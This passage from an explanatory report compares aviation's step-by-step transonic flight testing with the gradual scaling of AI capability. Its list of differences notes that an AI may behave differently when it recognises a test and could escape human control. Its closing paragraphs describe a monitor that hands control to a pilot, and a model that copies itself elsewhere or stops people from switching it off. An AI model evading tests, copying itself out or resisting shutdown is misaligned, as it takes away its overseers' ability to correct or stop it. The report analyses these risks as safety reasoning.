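No one seems to have applied the transonic problem itself to AI, so the comparison here is this report's own. The nearest published comparison is Michael O'Connor's *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023). O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, recommends envelope expansion, in which testers start where they are most confident, extend the proven range in small steps, and use the results to set limits for ordinary users. He warns that an AI system's limits are harder to define than an aircraft's and may change as the system learns.

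Yudkowsky and Soares also use aviation, but to criticise AI companies. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, they quote an accident report that recorded how many flights an engine's fan blades had made before cracking. They see no comparable care in how AI companies approach superintelligence.

The P-38 supports the claim that a gradual increase can bring a sudden change in behaviour, since Lockheed had allowed for the extra drag but not for the loss of pitch control. Fixes that worked in one set of conditions, such as the fillet and the servo tabs, were useless or dangerous in another.

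However, the P-38's engineers could still learn what had gone wrong and try again after Virden's death and Kelsey's accident. In the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody would be left to do so. The aircraft record includes no such case, so it can't show how often engineers succeed when they have only one attempt.

The X-1 better supports Barak's argument. Its team analysed measurements between flights, drew on separate model tests, and had the movable stabiliser as a backup when the elevator failed. The aircraft's behaviour was far from smooth, so the small steps worked because the team could detect a change and recover from it.

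Geoffrey de Havilland's last flight, in the DH 108, was only slightly faster than an earlier practice run, but the aircraft broke up before he could recover. Barak's small steps would therefore be reassuring only if people could still correct a failure at the next level of ability.

Three differences make the AI problem harder:

- **Air does not react to being tested.** A shock wave formed at the same Mach number whether or not anyone was measuring it, so a wind tunnel could mislead engineers but could not try to. An AI model may behave differently because it recognises a test.
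- **Engineers knew the speed of sound in advance.** They could calculate roughly where trouble would start and concentrate their tests there, even though they did not know what form it would take. Nobody can calculate the level of ability at which an AI could escape human control.
- **A pilot could usually slow down.** Yeager could shut down the X-1's engine, and even a P-38 pilot in an uncontrolled dive could hope that denser air would give him back his controls.

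The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force lets AI fly, has a fallback like the X-1's. According to The Air Current, its safety system monitors more than 200 limits and, if the aircraft approaches one, disconnects the AI and gives control to a human pilot. This works because instruments can measure the limits continuously and the pilot knows how to fly the aircraft. An AI that writes software or does research has no comparable set of limits.

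A company can still switch off a model that runs on its own computers, which is the closest equivalent to shutting down the X-1's engine. The company loses that option if the model copies itself elsewhere or becomes able to stop people from switching it off.
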